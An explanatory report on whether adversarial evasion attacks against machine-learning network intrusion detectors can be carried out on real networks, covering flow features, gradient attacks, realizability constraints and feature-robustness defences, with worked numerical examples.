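# Why many adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors cannot be carried out on real networks

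## How a network intrusion detector turns traffic into features

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) watches network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Early systems relied on signatures, which are patterns people write to match known attacks. Many recent ones add a machine-learning model, which learns from examples of harmless and malicious traffic and then classifies new traffic. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), signatures raise few false alarms on well-defined attacks but miss new ones, while a detector that flags departures from normal activity can catch new attacks but tends to raise more false alarms, because the border between normal and abnormal is hard to draw.

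Someone who slightly changes an input to a trained model can often make the model misclassify it. Most early work on such attacks used images, and researchers later applied the methods to intrusion detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 such studies, many of which report large drops in performance. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, for example, a neural network's detection rate for denial-of-service attacks (attempts to overwhelm a service until it stops answering) fell from 97.3% to 47.6%. As elShehaby and Matrawy note, though, most attack research in this field is done without altering any traffic. The experimenters edit a table of statistics about traffic and feed the edited rows to the model. To judge whether an attacker could cause the same edits from the other end of a network connection, we need to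 know where the statistics come from.

### From the cable to a flow

Traffic crosses a network as packets, short blocks of data that each carry a header (addresses, port numbers, control flags) and usually some content, called the payload. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical deployment in which the border router, which connects an organisation's network to the internet, forwards all incoming traffic to the NIDS. Passive sensors are more common than inline ones, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic through a tap on the cable, so the original packets do not pass through it. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic and can block an attack, but the extra handling step delays packets.

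The first generation of NIDS inspected the payload. Apruzzese and colleagues grant that this method may be more accurate, but it fails on encrypted data and takes a lot of computing power for every packet. Many systems from the last decade or so therefore use summaries of a conversation, such as how long it lasted and how many bytes the two sides exchanged. These summaries take little space to store, and a sensor can collect them without decrypting anything.

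Each of these summaries describes one flow. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu et al., 2026) defines a flow in the usual way, as a sequence of packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. A reply swaps the source and destination, so it strictly belongs to a different flow. *Bidirectional Flow Export Using IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX)* (Trammell and Boschi, 2008), an internet standard, joins the two into a bidirectional flow and gives each measured quantity two values, one per direction. In intrusion research, "flow" mostly means a bidirectional flow.

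Forward packets come from the side that sent the first packet, and backward packets come from the other side. The labels don't indicate which side is hostile. When an outside attacker connects to a company's web server, the attacker's packets are forward and the server's are backward. When an infected machine inside the company contacts its controller on the internet, the infected machine's packets are forward.

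A flow begins with its first packet, but its end depends on a chosen rule. The most common rule is a fixed timeout, according to the internet-measurement group CAIDA. CICFlowMeter, an open-source program that much of this research relies on, normally ends a flow under TCP (the protocol that sets up and closes connections explicitly) at the packet that closes the connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing packet, so the program waits for a timeout. The user sets its length, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* gives 600 seconds as an example. A timeout that is too short splits one conversation into several records. Flow statistics also become available only after the flow has ended, which *IoTGeM* (2024), a study of attack detection for internet-connected devices, counts as a drawback.

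### The feature extractor and a worked example

A feature extractor is a program that turns packets into flow statistics. One example is CICFlowMeter, whose feature set Wu et al. call the de facto standard in flow-based intrusion detection research. CICFlowMeter outputs a table with one row per flow. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), each row has six identifying fields (addresses, ports, protocol and a flow number) and more than 80 statistics. These cover duration, packet counts, packet lengths, the gaps between packets, the number of packets with each TCP control flag, and the time a flow spent active or idle. CICFlowMeter computes many of them separately for the forward and backward directions, and some for the whole flow as well.

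The arithmetic can be done by hand. In the invented example below, a client opens a flow and exchanges seven packets with a server in two seconds. For simplicity, the example leaves out the TCP handshake, which sets up the connection, and bare acknowledgements, which are packets that only confirm receipt.

| Time (s) | Direction | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | forward | 60 |
| 0.1 | backward | 60 |
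| 0.5 | forward | 100 |
| 0.6 | backward | 500 |
| 1.0 | forward | 140 |
| 1.1 | backward | 240 |
| 2.0 | forward | 100 |

An extractor that computes eight features would reduce these packets to the following record.

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bytes | 60 + 100 + 140 + 100 | 400 |
| Backward bytes | 60 + 500 + 240 | 800 |
| Duration | 2.0 − 0 | 2.0 s |
| Bytes per second | 1,200 / 2.0 | 600 |
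| Packets per second | 7 / 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean packet length | 1,200 / 7 | 171.4 bytes |
| Mean gap between packets | (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 6 | 0.333 s |
| Longest packet | largest of the seven | 500 bytes |

Whole-flow figures can hide a large difference between the two directions. The mean packet length is 171.4 bytes overall, but 100 bytes forward and 266.7 bytes backward. The longest packet came from the server.

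The record leaves out much of the conversation, including the payload and the order of the packets. If the client had sent its 140-byte packet before its first 100-byte one, all eight values would be the same. Many different packet sequences can therefore produce the same record. Anyone can also type eight numbers into a row that no sequence of packets would produce.

### From the record to an alert

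Detectors usually preprocess the extractor's output before the model receives it, though they differ in how they do so. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposal for a more robust detector, follows a fairly typical sequence. It discards rows with infinite or missing values, drops non-numeric columns, and applies Z-score normalisation, which subtracts a feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. This puts byte rates in the thousands and gaps of a fraction of a second on comparable scales. If the byte rate in the training data averaged 1,000 bytes per second with a standard deviation of 800 (both figures are invented), the 600 bytes per second in the worked example would become −0.5. Finally, *SHIELD-IDS* compresses the columns into at most 50 weighted combinations, so its model receives mixtures of features rather than the byte rate itself.

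Other designs keep categories such as the protocol. Many learning algorithms accept only numbers, so designers replace each category with a group of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1 for any flow. Alatwi and Morisset describe this method, called one-hot encoding, as the common way to handle such features.

Preprocessing ends with a list of numbers called the feature vector, which is all the information about the flow that reaches the model. The model may be a decision tree, a neural network or another kind of classifier. An organisation that runs its own detector can train the model on ordinary traffic from its own network as the benign examples. For the malicious examples, Apruzzese and colleagues mention synthetic attacks and outside security feeds. In operation, the trained model assigns each new vector to a class, and the sender of the traffic is not told the result. If the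 class is malicious, the NIDS sends an alert to the console of the people who manage the network. They decide which alerts to pursue, since with millions of events a day they could not inspect the traffic itself by hand.

### How an evasion attack works on a model

An evasion attack changes malicious input after the model has been trained, so that the model classifies it as benign. An attack on the training data is called poisoning. Researchers group evasion attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between.

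Papers differ on what "black-box" means. Apruzzese and colleagues use it for an attacker who can submit inputs and see how the model classifies them. elShehaby and Matrawy also include attackers who cannot see any classifications. Such an attacker can alter traffic blindly, or train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on similar data and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the detector.

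The standard way to compute an evasive change uses the model's gradient. A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x whose true label is y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives the direction in which to change each number in the input to increase the error. If the true label is "attack", increasing the error moves the model's output towards "benign". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), which moves every element of the input up or down by the same small amount ε. On the normalised scale of the invented example, an ε of 0.1 shifts the byte rate by 80 bytes per second and every other feature by a tenth of its own standard deviation. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average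 size m, these shifts move the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied projected gradient descent (PGD) in depth in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller size α, and after each step it moves the result back to the nearest point of an allowed set around the original input. Each repetition computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the move back. Both methods need the gradient, so the attacker needs either white-box access or a surrogate.

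The assumption behind these formulas is reasonable for images, because changing one pixel leaves its neighbours as they were and any combination of permitted values still makes a valid picture. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The classification changed, although a viewer could not see the difference. Mądry and colleagues write that the allowed set for images should contain pictures that look alike. A box in which each pixel may move by up to ε, whatever the others do, is a reasonable approximation to that set. Flow features are not independent in this way, because all eight values in the worked example come from the same seven packets, and a sender can change the values only by changing the packets.

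### The benchmark tables

Three public datasets recur throughout this research. NSL-KDD, from 2009, is a cleaned version of a 1999 competition dataset in which Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found that about three quarters of the records were duplicates. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) counts 148,517 connection records in NSL-KDD, each with 41 features. CIC-IDS2017 holds some 2.8 million flows recorded over five days in July 2017, about a fifth of them malicious. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* describes a test network that combined simulated users with attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and botnets. Its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, used Amazon's cloud, with 50 attacking machines and a mock organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers.

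NSL-KDD was the most common dataset in the studies that Alatwi and Morisset reviewed, at 27%. They consider it outdated. The German research group FKIE-CAD traces its data to synthetic network activity from a 1998 evaluation and advises using it with reservations, if at all. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) still lists it among the three most common datasets in intrusion detection, along with CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15.

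The two newer datasets come both as raw packet captures and as tables of CICFlowMeter features with a label on every row. Experimenters usually use the tables. For the 2018 data, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recommends the tables to anyone who wants to apply AI techniques, and the captures to those who want to try a new extractor. The tables save a good deal of work, because anyone who starts from the captures, which total about 51 gigabytes for the 2017 data, has to run an extractor and then label each flow by matching its addresses, ports and times against the schedule of attacks. Shared tables also make scores easier to compare. The University of New Brunswick recommends NSL-KDD partly for this reason, since it is small enough for researchers to run on the complete set without drawing their own samples. Tables are also convenient for attack research because FGSM and PGD operate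 on arrays of numbers, and a normalised feature table is already such an array.

An experimenter who starts from the table of extracted features inherits any errors the extractor made. An attack that edits a feature vector in this table directly is a feature-space attack. The edited vector goes straight to the model, so nothing checks whether a sender could have produced traffic with those features. A problem-space attack changes the packets, or the program that sends them, and the extractor then computes the features from the resulting traffic.

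## What it means for an adversarial attack to be realizable

An attack on a network detector is realizable if the assumed attacker can produce it as real traffic and the traffic still achieves the attack's purpose. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues used the term for attacks that change the malicious object itself, rather than its features, and keep it working. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues formally defined the conditions such an attack must meet. They developed their definitions mainly for malware, but the definitions apply to any detector that computes features from an underlying object.

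### The two kinds of attack, defined

The problem space Z contains every object the detector might face. For a flow-based NIDS, an object z is the packets of one flow. The feature space X contains lists of n numbers. A feature mapping φ turns an object into its features, x = φ(z), and in a NIDS it includes both the feature extractor and the preprocessing that follows. The model gives x a score h for each class and picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the attack objective that Pierazzi and colleagues use reduces to

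f(x) = h_malicious(x) − h_benign(x),

and the model classifies x as benign when f(x) < 0.

A feature-space attack starts from the feature vector x of a malicious flow and looks for a list of changes δ:

minimise f(x + δ) over δ, subject to δ ⊨ Ω.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω is a set of constraints on the feature changes, such as a maximum size. The attack succeeds if the best change, δ*, gives f(x + δ*) < 0. FGSM and PGD both search this way, with Ω as a box around x.

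A problem-space attack starts from the packets. A transformation sequence T applies one or more changes to an object in order, and each change adds, removes or modifies some part of it. The attacker's problem becomes

minimise f(φ(T(z))) over T, subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ,

where Γ is a set of constraints on the altered object. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, write the same pair of problems for network traffic, with the extractor E and the classifier C as separate functions. A feature-space attack minimises C over feature vectors. An attack on traffic minimises C(E(t)) over altered traffic t, and Han and colleagues allow only alterations that preserve the traffic's malicious function.

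### Why a gradient step does not tell the attacker which packets to send

To carry out a feature-space attack on a network, the attacker needs packets whose features are x + δ*. Finding them is the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that φ usually has no inverse. As in the worked example, several objects can share one feature vector, and some vectors belong to no object.

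An attack can sometimes work without an inverse. An image classifier computes its internal features from the pixels in differentiable steps, so the gradient can pass back through those steps and show how each pixel should change. According to Han and colleagues, the step from traffic to features in a NIDS is neither invertible nor differentiable. A derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but the number of packets can only change by whole packets. Some features vary smoothly with packet timing, but only while the number of packets and the limits of the flow stay the same. Delaying a packet past the timeout moves it into a different record.

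Suppose a gradient calculation shows that the model would classify the seven-packet flow from the worked example as benign if its byte rate rose from 600 to 680 bytes per second and its other seven features stayed the same. The client could raise the byte rate to 680 in at least three ways. The table assumes that the server's replies don't change, so the backward bytes and the longest packet stay the same.

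| Feature | Original | Lengthen the client's packets by 160 bytes in total | Add a 160-byte packet from the client | Send the last packet 0.235 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second | 600 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Forward bytes | 400 | 560 | 560 | 400 |
| Duration (s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.765 |
| Packets per second | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.97 |
| Mean packet length (bytes) | 171.4 | 194.3 | 170.0 | 171.4 |
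| Mean gap (s) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.294 |

None of the three columns matches the calculated vector, and no other packets could, because 1,200 bytes in two seconds is 600 bytes per second. The three results also have different feature values, so the model may classify them differently. The attacker therefore has to search for packets that the model misclassifies. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish gradient-driven searches, which use an approximate inverse of φ to pick promising changes, from problem-driven searches, which start with random changes to the object and use the results to guide later ones.

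### The four constraints on a real object

The constraints in Γ come in four types. Pierazzi and colleagues found all four in earlier work, but never together.

Available transformations are the changes an attacker can make. In one attack on Windows malware, the attacker only appends bytes to the end of the program, leaving the malicious code unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Android apps by adding code taken from harmless apps, without removing anything. On a network, an attacker can send extra packets, lengthen its own packets or wait between them. Traffic has no exact equivalent of the added app code, which never runs, because each extra packet crosses the network and may draw a reply.

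The next constraint, preserved semantics, requires the altered object to do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both objects must pass. For a malicious PDF, a test might open the file in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and check that it still makes its malicious network connections. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) adopts a similar rule for intrusion detection, where altered flows "must maintain their attack behavior". Testing this would require a target machine as well as the attacker's packets. The traffic must also remain valid communication because, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, the destination immediately discards packets with faulty headers.

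Robustness to preprocessing means that routine processing does not undo the attacker's change. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operation A that the attacker expects. Here, preprocessing covers only steps outside machine learning, such as a program analyser that strips out unused code. Feature scaling, which counts as preprocessing in a detector's own pipeline, is part of φ instead. The nearest counterpart for traffic is probably a firewall that drops or rewrites unusual packets before they reach the sensor.

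Plausibility means that the object would look genuine to a person who inspected it, and checking this often takes human judges. This condition applies least directly to networks, because nobody looks at most flows. Apruzzese and colleagues require that the altered traffic not trigger other detection mechanisms, which suits networks better. A burst of extra packets might evade the model but still trigger a simple limit on traffic volume.

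*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) applies this framework beyond software, modelling problem-space constraints for detectors that represent communications as a graph. An attacker cannot insert a node into that graph directly, but can add one by contacting a device that was not previously part of the network.

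### Side-effect features

A transformation that satisfies all four constraints usually alters more features than the attacker wanted. Pierazzi and colleagues collect the unwanted changes in a side-effect vector η, so that

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

In the table's second option, which adds a packet, δ* is the increase of 80 in the byte rate. The vector η contains 160 extra forward bytes, 0.5 more packets per second, a mean packet length 1.4 bytes shorter and a mean gap about 0.048 seconds shorter. In an Android app, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and imported code, and any of these may also count as a feature.

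Side effects do not follow any particular direction of the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker. How much they matter depends on where the feature-space attack stopped. If it found the point within Ω that the model rates as most benign, moving to a realizable point cannot increase the model's confidence that the flow is benign. If it stopped just past the decision boundary, as one attack in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* does, even a small side effect may make the model classify the flow as malicious again.

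### What a feature-space result can establish

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω (their Theorem 1). Suppose that a sequence T succeeds, and that its steps change the features by δ₁, δ₂, …, δₖ, which sum to δ†. Then f(x + δ†) < 0. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, δ† also satisfies Ω, so it solves the feature-space problem.

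This makes feature-space experiments useful for ruling out attacks, provided that Ω permits everything the attacker could do. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) solves the evasion problem exactly for two tree-based detectors inside a box around each flow. If such an exact search finds nothing, no realizable attack exists within the box. The attacker may still be able to leave the box, because a large change in the features can be easy to make. Tong and colleagues give the example of padding a program with many instructions that do nothing.

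The Android experiment shows that a limit on the size of changes can be misleading. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a classifier hardened to force attackers to change more features. Their attack did have to change more, but it still succeeded on every app that their code-transplanting tool could process, usually in under 100 seconds per app. (The tool failed on between 10.5% and 26.7% of apps, depending on the setting.) Counting changed features had therefore overstated how well the classifier was protected. So a poorly chosen Ω can either admit vectors that nobody can produce or exclude changes that an attacker would find easy.

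Theorem 1 gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. A second theorem makes it sufficient by also requiring that, for every change δ permitted by Ω, the attacker knows a valid transformation that produces exactly the features x + δ. Images come close to meeting this requirement, but flow features do not, as the byte rate shows. The requirement may still hold for a subset of the features, and the attacker can then search only over those.

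### Five questions behind the word "unrealistic"

Researchers call an adversarial example unrealistic for several reasons. The five questions below distinguish these reasons. The list and its order are original to this report, but most of the questions appear in some form in existing papers.

1. Are the values well formed?
2. Does any packet sequence yield the vector?
3. Can this attacker cause that sequence?
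4. Does the attack still work?
5. Could the attacker have found the change?

A feature's value is well-formed if the extractor could output it for that feature, considered alone. An attack that adds 0.1 to a yes-or-no flag that already equals 1 produces 1.1, which is not well-formed. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. Experimenters can repair most such faults automatically. Zaro clips each value to the range in the training data, rounds counts to whole numbers, and reorders each minimum, mean and maximum so that they are consistent. Extractors sometimes output infinite values for real traffic, so a value that seems impossible may still be well-formed.

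A vector can be well formed even if no packets could produce it. In the record with 1,200 bytes, two seconds and 680 bytes per second, each number is ordinary, but they contradict each other because 1,200 bytes over two seconds is 600 bytes per second. *SoK* (2023), a survey of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, warns that methods which change a few features freely can leave values incompatible with the rest. Zaro therefore measured separately how often the repaired vectors broke the equations that link flow features.

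Even when suitable packets exist, the attacker may be unable to produce them. Suppose an attacker is guessing passwords on a server that answers each wrong guess with the same 240-byte message, and the feature vector that would evade the detector requires 900-byte replies. Many servers send replies of that length, so such traffic is possible, but the attacker cannot make this server send them. A botnet operator who runs both the infected machine and its controller could choose message sizes in both directions. Whether an attacker can produce the required traffic therefore depends on the attacker's position, and papers often leave this unresolved. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) notes that earlier work, including that of Pierazzi and colleagues, does not by itself specify which flow features a sender can change directly, which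 it can only influence, and which it cannot control.

An attacker may also be able to send the traffic but gain nothing from it. Suppose a flood of requests makes a web server stop answering. If the attacker slows down to one request every ten seconds, the flows may look like an ordinary visitor's, but the server can easily handle them. Even a small change can stop an attack from working. Tong and colleagues note that removing a single JavaScript tag can disable a malicious PDF.

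Finally, a change that works may be one the attacker had no way to find. Apruzzese and colleagues describe malware that adds delays to its communication so that its flows last longer. Suppose that a delay of 1.7 seconds gets an infected machine past a detector, and that the experimenter found this figure using the model's gradient. An outsider who has never seen the model, its features or its outputs has no reason to choose 1.7 seconds over 0.4 or 6. The outsider might pick the right delay by luck, but the experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

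A problem-space attack can still fail this last test. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their Android attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, reasoning that a defence should not depend on secrecy. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who acts only on the network, must keep the attack fully effective, and cannot see the detector's predictions.

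### Impossible changes and costly ones

If no sequence of packets yields a given feature vector, no attacker can produce that vector by sending traffic. Only an attacker who has taken over the feature extractor could pass it to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that somebody with that much control over the defence would have more direct ways to reach their goal.

Whether an attacker finds an evasive change depends on resources and chance. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that any attack is possible but that some take more resources. A determined attacker could, for example, buy the same commercial detector as the target and experiment on it in private, which is expensive and may fail but is possible. The resources needed also differ between targets and may fall over time, for instance if a vendor publishes its feature list. However, no amount of resources can produce a flow that carries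 1,200 bytes in two seconds and averages 680 bytes per second.

Critics often don't separate the two kinds of objection. In their title, elShehaby and Matrawy use "impractical" to cover an outsider's lack of access to the feature vector, the difficulty of learning which features a detector uses, and the dependencies between features. As one example, they write that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. This is true if the number of packets is fixed, but an attacker can do both by adding packets. In the worked example, the client could send one more request at 0.7 seconds, receive an answer at 0.8 seconds, and delay its last packet to 2.1 seconds. The flow would then last 2.1 seconds instead of 2.0, while the mean forward gap would fall from 0.667 to 0.525 seconds and the mean backward gap from 0.5 to 0.333.

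Showing that a vector is impossible rules out that example but does not show that the detector is safe, since a realizable vector nearby might also evade it. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* argues that attackers can still craft evasive examples when a sizeable subset of features must stay fixed. Impossible vectors may also be useful for defence. Tong and colleagues retrained PDF malware detectors on feature-space attacks, then tested them against a realizable attack. Retraining worked for detectors based on file content but not for those based on file structure. The structure-based detectors became robust once the researchers barred the simulated attacker from changing "conserved" features, which cannot be altered individually without breaking the malware.

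It helps when a paper states which kind of claim it is making. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes its test as an "aggregate feature-space stress test". The test can recompute derived totals when the features behind them change, and it measures how the model reacts to shifted inputs. The separate claim that someone could send the corresponding traffic needs evidence from packets.

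## The attacker controls only one side of the conversation

Many flow features describe the victim's replies. In a typical benchmark attack, the attacker is an outsider connecting to someone else's server, so they do not send those replies. An experiment that edits the reply statistics therefore gives the attacker control they would not have. elShehaby and Matrawy raise this objection about backward packet counts, backward bytes and the gaps between backward packets, all of which depend on how the receiving system behaves.

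The argument is sound for an attacker who runs one endpoint and cannot affect what the other sends. Some attackers run both, and many can influence the replies they get. The argument is also of little use for judging features that combine packets from both directions, such as the byte rate.

### Sorting features by who sets them

CICFlowMeter's features fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Who sets the value when a client attacks a server |
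|---|---|---|
| Forward only | forward bytes, longest forward packet, gaps between forward packets | the client |
| Backward only | backward bytes, longest backward packet, gaps between backward packets | the server |
| Mixed | duration, bytes per second, longest packet in either direction | both |
| Protocol or operating system | protocol number, TCP flag counts, initial window size | mostly the network software on each machine |

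(The initial window size is the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a TCP connection.)

The groups overlap. The number of forward packets per second depends partly on the server, because the extractor divides the forward packet count by the duration of the whole flow, and the server may send the last packet. Attackers can also override some of the values their own operating system normally sets. An attack by Han and colleagues, for example, changes the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet may cross.

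Zaro decided which features a simulated attacker could edit by assuming that the attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. This rule makes 42 of the 82 features controllable. The other 40, including all the backward statistics, the flag counts and the initial window sizes, stay fixed. Of the controllable features, 20 describe forward packets and 22 are mixed, so only about a quarter of all the features describe the attacker's packets alone.

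The fixed group has a similar problem because it includes the ratio of download to upload, which an attacker can change by sending more. In the seven-packet worked example, one extra client packet changes the ratio, counted in packets, from 3/4 to 3/5.

### Mixed features have limits in one direction

The worked example shows how much of a mixed feature the client controls. Suppose that the server's three packets and the two-second duration stay the same, and let F be the number of bytes the client sends. The byte rate is

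(F + 800) / 2,

which cannot fall below 800 / 2 = 400 bytes per second, whatever the client sends. The client can raise the rate simply by sending more. Similarly, the longest packet in the flow is either the server's 500-byte packet or something longer from the client, so the client can raise this feature above 500 but cannot lower it. The shortest packet has the opposite limit. Because the server sent a 60-byte packet, the client can lower the minimum but cannot raise it above 60.

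A feature-space attack that treats these values as freely adjustable can raise or lower them. If the attack follows the gradient to a byte rate of 350 bytes per second, no choice of client packets will produce that rate within two seconds. The client could lower the rate by waiting, since 1,200 bytes over four seconds average 300 bytes per second, but this would also double the duration and the mean gap between packets.

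Zaro treats the byte rate and the maximum and minimum packet lengths as controllable, while acknowledging that they depend partly on the victim. The paper defends this choice as conservative because it aimed to show that detectors score better against altered versions of known attacks than against unfamiliar attacks, and a weaker attacker would only have widened that gap. That reasoning would not apply to a paper that reports a successful evasion, because the extra freedom could inflate the result. Keeping every backward feature fixed, on the other hand, understates an attacker who can influence the victim's replies.

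The limits on which features the attacker could edit may also explain why Zaro's two tree-based detectors resisted the attacks better than expected. Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that many of their decisions use backward and flag features that the simulated attacker could not edit. If so, part of their robustness comes from that restriction and might not hold against an attacker who runs both endpoints.

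### Grading features by how hard they are to change

A list of controllable features treats each one as either open or closed to the attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, grade them instead. Their Perturb-ability Score runs from 0, for a feature that is extremely hard to change in real traffic without breaking the connection or the attack, to 1, for a feature that an attacker can change freely. The score is the geometric mean of five numbers:

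PS = (PS₁ · PS₂ · PS₃ · PS₄ · PS₅)^(1/5).

| Number | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PS₁ | Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and functional properties such as the service; otherwise 1 |
| PS₂ | Number of possible values | 1 above 255 values, falling steadily to 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature; 0 for a constant |
| PS₃ | Links to other features | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, where k is the number of correlated features |
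| PS₄ | Access | 0 for a backward feature with no correlated forward feature, 0.5 if it correlates with several, 1 if it correlates highly with one; 1 for forward and mixed features |
| PS₅ | Extent of the change | 0.5 for statistics such as means, which depend on packets throughout the flow; otherwise 1 |

PS₄ treats features that compare several flows the same way it treats backward features. The formula multiplies the five numbers, so a single zero makes the whole score zero.

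If the length of the longest forward packet correlates with three other features and has no other deductions, its PS₃ is 0.5625 and its total score is 0.89. The mean forward packet length, with the same three correlations, also loses half a point under PS₅, so its total is 0.78. A backward feature that correlates with no forward feature scores 0.

elShehaby and Matrawy put features that score exactly 0 in the low class and those that score at least 0.87 in the high class, with the medium class in between. The upper cut-off is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature can have one number as low as 0.5 and still be in the high class if the rest are 1. Links to other features can therefore never move a feature out of the high class by themselves, because PS₃ always stays above 0.5. This was deliberate, since some attackers make changes blindly and do not need features to move in particular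 directions. elShehaby and Matrawy expect practitioners to adjust the cut-offs for their own networks.

| Dataset | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 25 | 4 | 18 | 47 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected version | 38 | 19 | 31 | 88 |

The access criterion is more questionable. elShehaby and Matrawy use Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the relationship between two quantities in the recorded data fits a straight line. Backward bytes might correlate with forward packets because the dataset contains many long downloads. That correlation would not show that a particular attacker can make a particular server send more.

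### A detector that uses only hard-to-change features

A detector could leave out the features that attackers can easily change. To test how this would affect detection, elShehaby and Matrawy trained four kinds of model on only the low-score features, which are harder to change. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks that the model detects. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network scored 0.9557 with all features and 0.9544 with only the low-score ones, while a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) went from 0.9607 to 0.9585. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, every model stayed above 0.998.

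These losses are small, but scores so close to the maximum may hide differences that would matter on harder data. The low class also includes the destination address and port, which the experimenters converted into a geographical region and an application. In a test network with few victims, the destination might help identify attack flows. The experimenters left out the addresses on a third dataset, made of malware traffic, and F1 was still at least 0.989, which partly answers this concern.

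They also tested the detectors against an attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds random bytes to the packets themselves, without any knowledge of the model. Before the defence, the attack succeeded in 39.4% of UDP attempts and 22.5% of TCP attempts against a support vector machine, and in 38.4% of UDP attempts against a convolutional neural network. It never succeeded against the other two models. Once the detectors used only low-score features, the success rate was zero for all four.

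This zero follows almost directly from the design, because padding changes packet lengths and byte totals, and the model no longer receives those features. The experiment does not show how the detector would perform against an attacker who targeted the low-score features, for example by drawing different replies from the server.

To protect a detector that has already been trained, elShehaby and Matrawy replaced the easily changed features with typical values, without retraining the model. This also blocked the padding attack, but on the malware data the support vector machine's F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.442. Further adjustments raised its F1 on malicious traffic to 0.82.

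### Requests can change the replies

A server's replies depend on the client's requests. Suppose the client in the worked example makes a different request, which the server answers with 300 bytes instead of 500. The backward total drops from 800 to 600 bytes, so the lower limit on the byte rate over two seconds drops from 400 to 300 bytes per second. The longest packet in the flow is now 300 bytes. The earlier limits therefore hold only if the server's replies stay the same.

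How much an attacker can vary the replies depends on the attack. The password guesser in the earlier example gets the same refusal every time, while a program that copies a website can request long or short pages. elShehaby and Matrawy list backward packet and byte counts among the features that published attacks might change, for instance when an attack by Yan and colleagues repeats a request. They based the list on their reading of the papers and their knowledge of networks.

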